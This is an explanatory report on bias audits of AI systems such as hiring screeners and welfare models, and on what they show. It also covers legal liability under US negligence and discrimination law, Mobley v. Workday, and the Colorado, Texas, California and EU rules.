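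The grounds for a conclusion determine how long it will last. If experts judge a model safe because its abilities are limited, their judgment may not hold once the company builds a more capable one. Similarly, two auditors might agree that a résumé screener does little harm, one because it treats women fairly and the other because only one small employer uses it. If the vendor signs up a hundred more employers, the second auditor's reason no longer applies.

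METR also examined whether the evidence supported the conclusions in its reviews of another risk, that AI will automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR had much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

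Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research and how it governs and reviews these reports. The timing does not show that METR's criticism prompted the changes or that they improved safety.

### Finding a fault, repairing it and reducing harm

People who call an audit a success may mean that experts found a fault, that the organisation repaired it, or that fewer people came to harm. Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose an audit finds that the résumé screener wrongly rejects 60 of 150 suitable women. The vendor retrains the model, and the number falls to 15 in a test on the same résumés. This is good evidence that the vendor repaired the fault. But if interviewers still turn down women with career breaks, the employer may hire no more women than before.

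To find out whether the repair reduced harm, the employer has to follow real applicants. It could introduce the new model at half of its warehouses, chosen at random, and compare how many suitable women get jobs in the two groups. Few organisations publish such studies. Even in the health-care case, the 84% reduction in bias came from a test of a new prediction target, which could not show whether sicker patients later got better care.

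Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits do not guarantee accountability, because they only produce information that other people must understand and use. Whether anyone does so depends partly on who sees the results and what those people can do about them.

### The Gender Shades audits

The best-known evidence that publicity can lead companies to fix biased products is now mainly of historical interest. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test three commercial products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

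Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives their results.

| Company | Named in the original audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
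| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the original audit improved substantially in little more than a year, while Amazon and Kairos still made errors at rates similar to those it had found. Public criticism probably explains much of the difference. However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew that the researchers used official portraits, and good results on those may not carry over to security-camera footage.

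The two audits are strong evidence that experts found a fault and fairly strong evidence that companies repaired it. They do not measure harm, because they included no follow-up of people the software had misclassified. A lower error rate also does not show whether a company should sell such software at all. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed people's gender.

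### What New York City's hiring-audit law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* by the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

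If a tool selects applicants, the auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

The impact ratio calculated at the median can be very different from the ratio at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 540 of the 1,000 men and 260 of the 600 women score above the résumé screener's median. The rates are 54% and 43%, so women's impact ratio is 0.80, but at the employer's cut-off it is only 0.67. An auditor could publish the 0.80 figure and still follow the rules exactly.

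The law does not set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that result and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. It also does not require tests for bias by age or disability, so an audit could comply without checking whether the software can read blind applicants' résumés. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

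The employer must get the audit from an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) identified 11 auditors behind the reports published up to early November 2024. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports, and BABL AI produced 16%. The law places no duty on vendors, even though they usually hold the training data and know how the model works.

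### Why a missing audit need not prove a breach

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for employers' audits as a determined job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

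The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a visible audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may not know about the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have commissioned an audit and either decided not to publish it or published it where the students didn't find it. A missing notice has another innocent explanation, since employers may send notices to candidates by email or post. Only some of these employers would be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

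The compliance rate cannot be calculated because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. If it covered 20 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 published audits would mean that 70% had met the publication rule, but if it covered 200, only 7% would have. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot establish whether an employer has complied.

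Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool if an employer relies only on its output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that automatically rejects everyone below the résumé screener's cut-off is covered. Another employer could buy the same model, tell recruiters to give the score no more weight than their own reading of the résumé, and fall outside the law. An outsider would have to watch the recruiters at work to know whether they followed that instruction.

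When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

Some employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, with a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing impact ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the reason is unknown.

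### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later examined 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are compatible because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. If an audit reports 25 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one does is also about 53%. The samples also differ, since the later study covers a longer period.

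The second figure is more useful for deciding where to look for problems, but neither is a good estimate of how often hiring tools discriminate, because the employers that published audits may not be typical and a low ratio for a small group may be due to chance.

The audits also lacked much of the information needed to interpret them. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and sometimes for more applicants than had given it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If x applicants have no recorded group, a group's true selection rate lies between

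selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Both limits assume that all the unidentified applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that they were all rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they were all selected. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 1,000 men and 135 of 500 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex, the ratio could be as low as 0.75 or as high as 1.31.

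By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the identified applicants, the share fell to 28%, a more plausible figure, though the true mix is unknown.

Some audits barely tested the tool. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants, which the law permits when there are too few records. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random, which would show little difference between groups however biased the tool was. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so the employer in the running example could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

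The published reports therefore show that auditors can calculate unequal rates, but they are poor evidence about any one employer. Comparing reports from different years does not help much either, because Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and many audits did not make clear whether the tool had changed in the meantime.

### The State Comptroller's review

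New York State's Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Enforcement relied on complaints, which were hard to make. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line and that most never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received very few complaints, but this is weak evidence that employers complied, because applicants may not know that software rejected them and cannot easily report it if they do.

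The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found few problems. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. All 32 companies had already published audits, so the review did not cover companies that had published none. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

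The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to use more technical expertise when reviewing audits. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and could gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the department's refusals does little to support the case for it.

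Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Stricter enforcement could lead to more and better audits of hiring tools, but it would not by itself get flawed tools fixed, because the law lets an employer keep using a tool whatever the audit finds.

The law may also have discouraged employers from using AI hiring tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using them even though the city was not enforcing the rules. This protects applicants from a biased model, but they may instead face biased recruiters, whom the law does not require anyone to audit. Wright and colleagues conclude that the public evidence cannot show whether the law has reduced or increased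 discrimination.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam did much more than New York's law requires. The city built a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, so staff could investigate them. It consulted outside experts, tested the model for bias, and asked a council that included welfare recipients for its views. The council opposed the project. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project.

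The developers left sensitive traits such as nationality and sex out of the inputs, but the first version of the model still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch nationals. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. In tests, this largely removed the difference. But when the city tried the reweighted model on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than other applicants.

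A correction might work in testing and fail in use for several reasons. The model had learned from people whom the city had already investigated, and they may have differed from those who applied during the pilot. The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose a pilot includes 300 men and 300 women whose applications are in order, and the model has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of them. The error rates for men and women could still differ by nearly five percentage points in either direction. A correction can also close the gap that developers are watching while widening another.

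The vendor of the résumé screener could make the same mistake if it equalised error rates on last year's applicants and assumed they would stay equal. It should check the corrected model on new applicants, including groups that had no problem before the correction, while recruiters still read every résumé.

Amsterdam's experts found a real fault in the model, and the city's developers fixed it by the measure they had chosen, but the pilot showed that the fix did not last. The pilot was valuable because it revealed this before the city adopted the model, and because officials were willing to act on a disappointing result. They ended the project, which spared later applicants the model's mistakes. Caseworkers went back to making the first check of each application. The city would have to measure their mistakes in the same way to know whether applicants were better off.

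## How testing can reduce legal liability

An employer that tests its résumé-screening model for bias can lower its legal risk in two ways. If it fixes the bias it finds, the model treats fewer applicants unfairly, so fewer have a reason to sue. If someone sues anyway, the employer can use its test records to argue that it took reasonable care or that the model did not discriminate.

Suppose the employer has a 10% chance of facing a lawsuit over the screener this year, and a 50% chance of losing that lawsuit and paying $1 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.50 × $1 million = $50,000. If removing the penalty for career breaks cuts the chance of a lawsuit to 6%, the expected loss falls to $30,000, a saving of $20,000. If good records then cut the chance of losing in court to 40%, the expected loss falls to $24,000, saving another $6,000. An employer that tests but repairs nothing misses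 the $20,000 saving, and its records may help the applicant instead.

### Negligence and the price of a test

To win a negligence claim, the person suing has to prove that the other party owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and by that failure caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

The American judge Learned Hand turned reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

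B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. When a precaution makes the harm less likely without ruling it out, P is the reduction in probability.

Take a developer of software that selects patients for extra care. An expert test would cost $60,000. Without it, there is a 4% chance that a fault in the software will cause patients $5 million of harm. With the test and the repairs that follow, the chance is 2%. The expected saving is

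(0.04 − 0.02) × $5,000,000 = $100,000

The test prevents $100,000 of expected harm for $60,000, so skipping it looks unreasonable. A second $60,000 test that lowered the chance from 2% to 1.5% would prevent only $25,000 of expected harm, so the developer could reasonably skip it. The formula includes the patients' losses, so the developer cannot excuse itself by pointing out that few of them would sue.

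A patient injured by untested software could still lose in court, because the test would have prevented only half of such injuries. American courts usually require proof that carelessness more likely than not caused the injury, and a 50% chance falls just short. The patient would need more specific evidence, such as an expert's opinion that any competent test would have included patients like them.

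A developer also cannot rely on its competitors being equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of tugboats that lost their barges in a storm argued that most tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Judge Learned Hand's court held them responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning would apply if no vendor of hiring software tested how its product treats applicants with career breaks.

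Courts rarely have numbers as neat as these because the probabilities are hard to estimate. FMEA scores, which are only ranks, cannot supply them. Jurors usually have to decide what a reasonable organisation would have done. A dated record of the harms a team considered, how likely it thought they were and why it chose its tests is useful evidence on that question, even if some of the estimates were wrong.

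Negligence law is more useful to an injured patient than to a rejected job applicant. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and a missed interview usually causes no injury or damage to property. Applicants therefore rely mainly on discrimination law.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black people than White people, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held them unlawful even without proof that the company meant to discriminate. Claims of this kind are called disparate-impact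 claims, and Congress added rules for them to Title VII in 1991.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes three steps in a claim that reaches trial. Different tests matter at each step.

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The screener's impact ratio of 0.67 for women, with a z of 4.4, would be strong evidence of a gap. The employer might reply with the ratio of 0.91 among applicants who have a forklift licence, if the job really requires one. The applicant also has to connect the gap to the screener and not, for example, to the wording of the advertisement. Paired résumés that differ only in a career break could establish this directly. If the parts of a selection process cannot be separated for analysis, Title VII lets a court treat the whole process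 as one practice, which helps applicants rejected by a model that nobody can take apart.

2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The usual evidence is a validation study, which checks whether scores predict performance. Suppose 85% of the employees who scored above 80 do the job well, compared with 60% of those who scored between 60 and 70. This supports the employer, provided that "well" means more than a biased manager's rating. An impact ratio is no help at this step because it contains no information about performance, so an employer that has paid only for bias audits will arrive without the evidence it needs.

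3. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Records of a search for a less discriminatory alternative are most useful here. An employer that compared 60 models and adopted the fairest of those that predicted performance equally well is in a good position to deny that it refused anything.

Title VII limits how employers can repair a gap. It forbids them to adjust scores or use different cut-offs according to race or sex, such as a lower cut-off for women. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

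Removing the penalty for career breaks from everyone's score is much safer, because the same rule then applies to men and women. It is safer still if the vendor makes the change before accepting applications and records a job-related reason for it, such as a finding that a two-year break does not affect performance. Some legal risk remains, because the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A rejected applicant could use that argument against a vendor that chose its model by comparing impact ratios.

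Good testing can also limit the damages an employer pays. Title VII allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so someone who wins a disparate impact case can receive lost wages and a court order but not punitive damages. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an employer need not pay punitive damages for a manager's discrimination if it was contrary to the employer's good-faith efforts to obey the law. A testing programme is evidence of such efforts as long as managers follow it.

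The Americans with Disabilities Act covers selection criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability, so a blind applicant can bring a claim even when there are too few blind applicants to show a statistically significant gap. Checking that the software can read blind applicants' résumés can therefore also reduce legal liability.

### The federal retreat since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. The EEOC removed its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring from its website on 27 January 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give these claims low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. None of these steps changed the text of Title VII, as Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on the liability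 of hiring-software vendors.

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel went further. In an opinion for the EEOC, it concluded that the agency's guidelines, including the ones that contain the four-fifths threshold, are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact is lawful only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. The opinion would make each step of a claim harder for applicants:

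| Step | What the opinion would require | What it would mean for the résumé screener |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Proof that the specific practice, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices, produced the gap | The applicant would have to separate the screener's effect from, say, differences in experience |
| Business necessity | Only a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose | The employer might need no validation study |
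| Alternative | Proof of an alternative that works equally well, taking account of cost and other burdens | A fairer model that was slightly less accurate would probably not count |

If the same standard applied to loans, the third change might have favoured Upstart, whose monitor was willing to accept a fairer model with a somewhat larger error.

The Justice Department overstated employers' protection from liability when it announced that businesses could now use aptitude tests, criminal-record checks and SAT scores (from a US college admissions test) and would not break Title VII merely because groups had different results. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the department's opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still lose disparate impact cases. The law firm also expects employers to use the opinion's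 arguments in court.

Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject those arguments in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They contend that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII. They have the better case on the current law. Congress put the three steps into the statute, and the second step refers to "business necessity", which is hard to read as covering practices that are merely reasonable or convenient. But the Supreme Court has warned that disparate impact claims without safeguards could encourage racial quotas, and it could still adopt some or all of the department's reading.

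For now, an employer is less likely to face a federal investigation over its screening software, but applicants can still sue, and so can state authorities under their own laws. Dropping bias tests would save money only if the courts agree with the Justice Department. The department's opinion also concerns Title VII, which doesn't cover age or disability, and the best-known lawsuit over hiring software relies heavily on age discrimination claims.

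### How a vendor can be liable: *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Workday did not decide whom to employ, so Mobley needed a legal reason to hold it responsible. He argued that Workday was an employment agency, which Title VII also covers. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected this because nothing suggested that Workday recruited candidates. He also argued that Workday was an agent of its customers, meaning that they had delegated part of their own work to it. Title VII defines "employer" to include an employer's agent, and the laws on age and disability have similar wording.

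In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the argument that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She let the disparate impact claims continue but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. She reasoned that, on Mobley's account, Workday's software did the work of an employer's staff by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria mechanically.

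An agent normally works under someone's control. Chang argues that the law requires only a right to control, which an employer can have over Workday's software even though it can't see or direct how the software reaches its recommendations. The employer can change the software's settings, check its results, overrule it or cancel the contract. Chang also argues that a vendor that only stores applications, without scoring them, would not be an agent. This reading is persuasive, and it gives vendors a reason to be precise about what their products do. A vendor that advertises a model as able to find the best candidates will have trouble arguing in court that the product only stores applications.

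In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group claim against Workday by older applicants. The group could be the largest of its kind, since Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. She reasoned that a company shouldn't escape a group claim just because the alleged discrimination was widespread. Workday has argued that age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. It said an earlier decision allowing them relied on the EEOC's interpretation, and that the Supreme Court has since told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The judge replied that the earlier decision did not depend on deferring to the agency.

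The latest major ruling came in June 2026. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a law firm's podcast, explains that the court let claims under California's employment law continue even for people who neither lived in California nor applied for jobs there, because they alleged that Workday designed, trained and ran the software from its California headquarters. The court also rejected Workday's argument that it could not be liable if its customers were not, because under California law an agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. The court dismissed one new claim, about race discrimination against Asian American applicants, because the plaintiffs had raised it too late.

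One claim in that ruling describes a fault much like the one in the résumé screener. An applicant with asthma and a history of cancer alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from employment gaps or medical leave. The court let the claim continue without deciding whether it was true. A vendor that tested only for sex bias might have treated career breaks as a problem for mothers and missed people who had stopped work because of illness.

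No court has found that Workday discriminated. The rulings so far mostly decide which claims the plaintiffs may try to prove, and other courts need not follow Judge Lin. But a vendor can no longer safely assume that only its customers will be sued. Employers face risk too. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, and warns of disputes over who pays and of later claims against employers.

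Bias tests also don't protect a company from some legal claims. Applicants have sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over the profiles it compiles of job seekers. The act gives people rights to know about and dispute certain reports on them, and a vendor could violate it even if its model treated every group equally.

### Laws that reward testing

Some legislators have passed or proposed laws that encourage testing by rewarding organisations for it. The strongest reward is a safe harbour, which protects an organisation from liability if it has taken specified steps, but most of these laws and bills offer weaker rewards.

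| Law or proposal | What testing can earn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's employment rules, in force since October 2025 | Evidence in the employer's favour | The court decides how much it is worth |
| Texas's AI act, in force since January 2026 | A defence when the organisation finds its own violation | Applies only to claims under that act |
| California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | Protection for developers of certified models | Limited to personal injury and property damage |
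| Colorado's 2024 act | A presumption of reasonable care | Replaced in 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 act | No special defence | Existing discrimination law decides the case |

California's rules apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring. Under these rules, anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what the results were and how the employer responded. An employer whose auditor tested last year's model on another company's applicants would therefore have only weak evidence for its defence. The rules also require employers to keep records from automated systems for four years, and their definition of an employer's agent can include a company that screens applicants for the employer.

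California's approach is better designed than an automatic defence because an employer gains little from a superficial test. But an employer can spend $60,000 on testing and not learn until trial whether the judge or jury thinks it was enough.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. An organisation has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red teaming, or through feedback from users and others. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework.

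To use this defence, an organisation must have found the problem as well as followed NIST's framework, though people sometimes describe it as protecting anyone who follows the framework. The defence is of limited use to the résumé vendor. Its model penalises career breaks by accident, which the act doesn't forbid, and the defence doesn't apply if a woman sues under Title VII or Texas employment law.

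SB 813, a California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, took a third approach. Its 2025 version would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models legal protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This could encourage developers to open their models to outside experts before anything goes wrong. It could also encourage certifiers to compete for customers by being lenient, as auditors paid by their clients may be. The protection would have made little difference to hiring, because rejected applicants rarely suffer injury or property damage.

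### Colorado's two acts

Colorado came closest to a general reward for testing AI systems for discrimination, but later abandoned the idea. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers of AI systems used in important decisions to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. An organisation that followed the act's detailed requirements would have been presumed to have taken such care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise. For an employer, the requirements included a risk-management programme, written assessments of the system's likely effects and a yearly review for discrimination.

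The legislature postponed these duties from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed SB 26-189, which drops both the duty of care and the presumption. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, describes the replacement as a set of duties to document systems, notify people, keep records and offer human review. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The section that repeals the old rules also takes effect on that date, so an employer with a dispute about a decision from the second half of 2026 should ask a Colorado lawyer whether anyone could invoke the 2024 act.

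As enacted, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* would require the résumé vendor to describe for employers the model's intended uses, the categories of its training data, its known limitations and how to use and monitor it. The vendor must also tell employers about significant updates. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the model. When the model materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the model's role in plain language and tell the applicant how to correct wrong information and request a review. Both companies must keep records for at least three years.

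The reviewer needs training, the authority to overrule the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. They must look at the underlying evidence and not "default to the system output". However, the employer only has to offer the review as far as it is commercially reasonable, and an employer with thousands of applicants may argue that it isn't.

The new act does not require bias testing. It requires vendors to disclose the limitations they know about, so a vendor that never tests how its model treats career breaks has less to disclose than one that does. Discrimination law only partly makes up for this weakness.

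The act may also fail to cover some biased systems. It exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to review, as long as they produce no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A vendor might claim this exemption for the language model that writes résumé summaries. If the model writes that an applicant "may find a young team challenging", the claim looks weak, because that is an inference and could easily keep the applicant from getting an interview.

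#### Who enforces the act, and who pays

Under section 6-1-1706, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company gets a notice and 60 days to fix it. The attorney general can skip this step for companies that break the rules knowingly or repeatedly, and this arrangement expires on 1 January 2030. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, based on adding 0.4 of a full-time post. New York City's experience suggests that such a small enforcement effort will depend on complaints and find few violations.

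The act gives applicants no new right to sue, but they keep the rights they already have. Under section 6-1-1707, the vendor and the employer can each still be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws for a decision that the model materially influenced, and courts must divide fault in proportion to each company's responsibility. If a rejected applicant wins $100,000, the court might find the vendor 70% at fault for the career-break penalty and the employer 30% at fault for telling recruiters not to read low-scoring résumés. The vendor's share would then be $70,000 and the employer's $30,000. Whether the applicant could collect the full amount from either one depends on existing law, which the act doesn't change.

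A vendor is liable under this section only if the employer used the model in a way the vendor intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to. If an employer uses a model sold for warehouse jobs to choose nurses, the vendor is not liable under the section for any resulting discrimination. A vendor can therefore limit its liability by honestly describing the context the model is meant for, as safety engineers do in a hazard analysis. It loses this protection if it advertises the model as suitable for every job.

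Test results can affect how blame is divided between the vendor of a hiring model and the employer that uses it. If the vendor found that the model underrates people with career breaks, the employer will probably bear more of the blame if it ignored the vendor's warning to read those résumés, and the vendor will probably bear more if it didn't disclose the problem.

Vendors and employers often agree that one will cover the other's legal losses, and Duane Morris advises employers to review such terms. In Colorado, a term that protects a company from paying for its own discriminatory acts or omissions in automated decisions will be void. The exception is for a vendor that supplied the required documents but whose customer used the model in an unintended way. Companies can still buy insurance.

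Obeying the act is not a defence to a claim under any other law. An employer could send every notice on time, offer every review and still lose a discrimination case. The 2024 act rewarded organisations for careful preparation. Its replacement is simpler to follow, but employers now have to test for their own reasons, to prevent discrimination and to have evidence if an applicant alleges it.

### The EU's AI Act

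The European Union's AI Act requires testing for high-risk uses of AI, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A vendor of résumé-screening software would have to run a risk-management process for as long as the product is in use. The vendor would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the model against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

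The data duties resemble work that statisticians and subject specialists already do. The vendor's data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the model will score. The vendor must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. Under strict conditions, it may use sensitive information such as ethnic origin to do this, which partly solves the problem of having to test for bias without knowing which group each person belongs to. The employer's duties include following the vendor's instructions, monitoring the system and assigning competent people to oversee it.

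A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. A vendor that follows official European technical standards can be presumed to meet the duties those standards cover. This presumption resembles the one Colorado abandoned, except that it concerns compliance with the AI Act and gives no immunity from discrimination claims.

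The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore sell an untested hiring screener in 2027 without breaking the high-risk rules, though its customers would still have to obey discrimination law.

EU equality directives already cover unintended bias. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Test results can help the employer do this, and a documented search for fairer alternatives helps show that the chosen model was necessary. An employer that has never tested its model may have only the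 vendor's assurances as evidence.

### Why discrimination alone is not product damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people can claim compensation from the manufacturer for damage caused by a defect without proving carelessness.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used only for professional purposes. The preamble lists discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial loss as harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. A woman who is denied an interview by biased screening software must therefore rely on discrimination law. If the rejection caused a recognised psychiatric illness,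 she could try to claim for it under the directive, but proving that the software caused the illness would be difficult.

The directive matters much more for medical AI. If biased software leaves a patient untreated and their health gets worse, the injury is damage that the directive covers. The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts can presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm. Failing to do the tests that the AI Act requires could therefore make it easier for the patient to win a product liability case.

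A developer that spent $60,000 on a sensible test has a good answer to a negligence claim, but a claim about a defect doesn't depend on whether the developer was careless. Testing helps against a defect claim mainly if it finds the defect and the developer repairs it. The developer may also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though EU countries can limit this defence. The relevant knowledge is what was available to the field, so a developer that didn't look cannot rely on its own ignorance.

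The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier but withdrew it in 2025, so national law still governs most of those claims.

### What insurers exclude and what they want to know

Insurance can pay for some of the liability that testing doesn't prevent, but different policies cover different parts. An employer usually needs employment practices insurance for discrimination claims, because general liability policies tend to exclude them. The résumé vendor is more likely to rely on professional or technology liability insurance, and should check that the policy covers discrimination claims by applicants, who are not its customers.

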